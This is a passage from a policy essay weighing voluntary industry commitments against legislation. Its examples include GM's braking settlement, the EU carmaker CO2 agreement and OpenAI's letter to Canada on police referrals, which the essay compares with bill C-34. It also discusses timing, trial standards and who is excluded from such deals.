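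The dates show only the order of events, and nobody knows what would have happened without the deals. In two cases, the documents do connect the promise to the lack of a rule. GM's settlement required the government to close its investigation, and NHTSA gave the carmakers' promise as a main reason for refusing to write a braking rule. But GM might have won in court, and NHTSA, which refused in the first week of 2017, shortly before a new administration took office, might have found another reason to do so.

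In the United States, at least, a bill's failure after a deal is weak evidence that the deal replaced a law, because Congress passes only about 2% of bills. The Railway Safety Act would probably have struggled even if the railways had promised nothing. Canadian governments with a majority usually pass their bills, so the failure of C-34 would be stronger evidence. But Canada had trouble legislating on this subject before OpenAI promised anything. According to the Lethbridge Herald (2026), rules the government proposed for social media companies in 2024 had not become law when the 2025 election was called.

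A deal and the lack of a law can also have the same cause. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that voluntary agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has already made a tax impossible. The White House pledge looks like an example, since the president did not want a statute and several of the companies did. In such a case, the deal would result from the lack of a law rather than cause it.

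In climate policy, by contrast, Böhringer and Rutherford report that campaigns for voluntary agreements led several rich countries to suspend plans for carbon taxes and other rules. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an article in the Review of Economic Studies, uses a more general model and finds that the option of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. Delay also seems to be the most common effect in the table. No deal clearly ended the chance of a law for good, except in the case of the GM recall, which became pointless as the trucks wore out.

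### Testing a standard or missing the moment

Supporters of deals can make a good case that a promise lets a government try out a standard before fixing it in law. In 1998, for example, European carmakers agreed with the European Commission to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. They missed the target, with an average still above 150 grams. In 2009 the EU replaced the agreement with a law that required 130 grams by 2015, with fines for each gram over the limit. By then officials had a decade of figures for each manufacturer and an agreed way of measuring emissions. The hate speech code likewise gave the Commission years of practice at testing platforms before the Digital Services Act.

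A private deal can serve as a trial for a law, but only if somebody records the results. Parliament should want to try rules like OpenAI's looser criteria for police referrals before fixing them in law. Because OpenAI has not published how many of its referrals were false alarms, legislators have learned almost nothing from nine months of using those criteria. Companies also choose what to try. Carmakers tried a chime to remind drivers of children left in cars, and Congress then required one before anybody had found out whether chimes save children or whether radar would save more.

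A government that wants a trial can also get one through a law, as Congress did when it made chemical plants report their releases. Parliament could do the same for chatbots by passing the disclosure parts of C-34 first and debating a duty to report once it has a couple of years of data. This would be somewhat slower than a letter, but the results would be public and cover OpenAI's competitors.

The most serious objection to deals is that they use up the short period after an incident in which a law can pass. Australia passed its law on violent videos 20 days after the Christchurch attack, and Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act about eight months after Enron collapsed. The rail safety bill cleared a Senate committee three months after the East Palestine derailment but got no further. If a minister spends the first two months after a disaster negotiating a letter and welcoming it, colleagues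 may have turned to other issues by the third.

Defenders of deals can answer that a law can still pass after the first chance following an incident is missed. Congress ordered both the braking rule and the rear-seat alert in 2021 without a new disaster, by putting them in a large infrastructure bill that many members wanted to pass for other reasons. The rail safety bill came back in 2026 in the same way. Legislating quickly also has drawbacks, as the vague wording of Australia's law shows.

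That answer is right about whether a law comes, but it doesn't adequately address when. Nearly six years passed between the consumer groups' request for a braking rule and Congress's order, and people meanwhile died in crashes that a stronger standard might have prevented. Governments can also negotiate without losing the chance to legislate. Canada's government took OpenAI's letter in February and introduced a bill in June, which is probably the best sequence in any of these cases. This was possible partly because officials were already drafting an online harms law, as The Logic reported. A minister without a draft already under way would find it much harder to do both.

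### Who has no say

Fleckinger and Glachant assume that the regulator who negotiates the deal acts in the public interest. They admit that, taken further, their reasoning might suggest abolishing Congress and giving the regulator all the power. Real negotiators have elections to win and limited information, and the people who would correct them are usually absent. Burn victims in the GM case had prepared to speak at a hearing that was cancelled because of the settlement. The families in Tumbler Ridge had no part in Solomon's call with Altman. Neither did ChatGPT's users, whom OpenAI is now more likely to report to the police, or its smaller competitors, which may one day have to meet a standard that OpenAI helped write.

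Legislatures and regulators let more people take part than private deals do, but not equally. At the heritage committee on 1 December, Miller had an hour to himself, while Geist shared a two-hour panel with other witnesses. The bill would ban social media accounts for teenagers under 16, who cannot vote. Fewer journalists will be watching when cabinet and the new commission settle the details. In writing its guidelines for calling the police, the commission does not have to consult the people whom officers may visit by mistake.

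Someone with no say in either process can still sue, as the Tumbler Ridge families have done. MediaPolicy.ca presents C-34 as a way to spare parents from relying on lawsuits after their children have died or been harmed. But a lawsuit lets victims demand the company's records, including the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, which neither a letter nor a committee hearing let them do.
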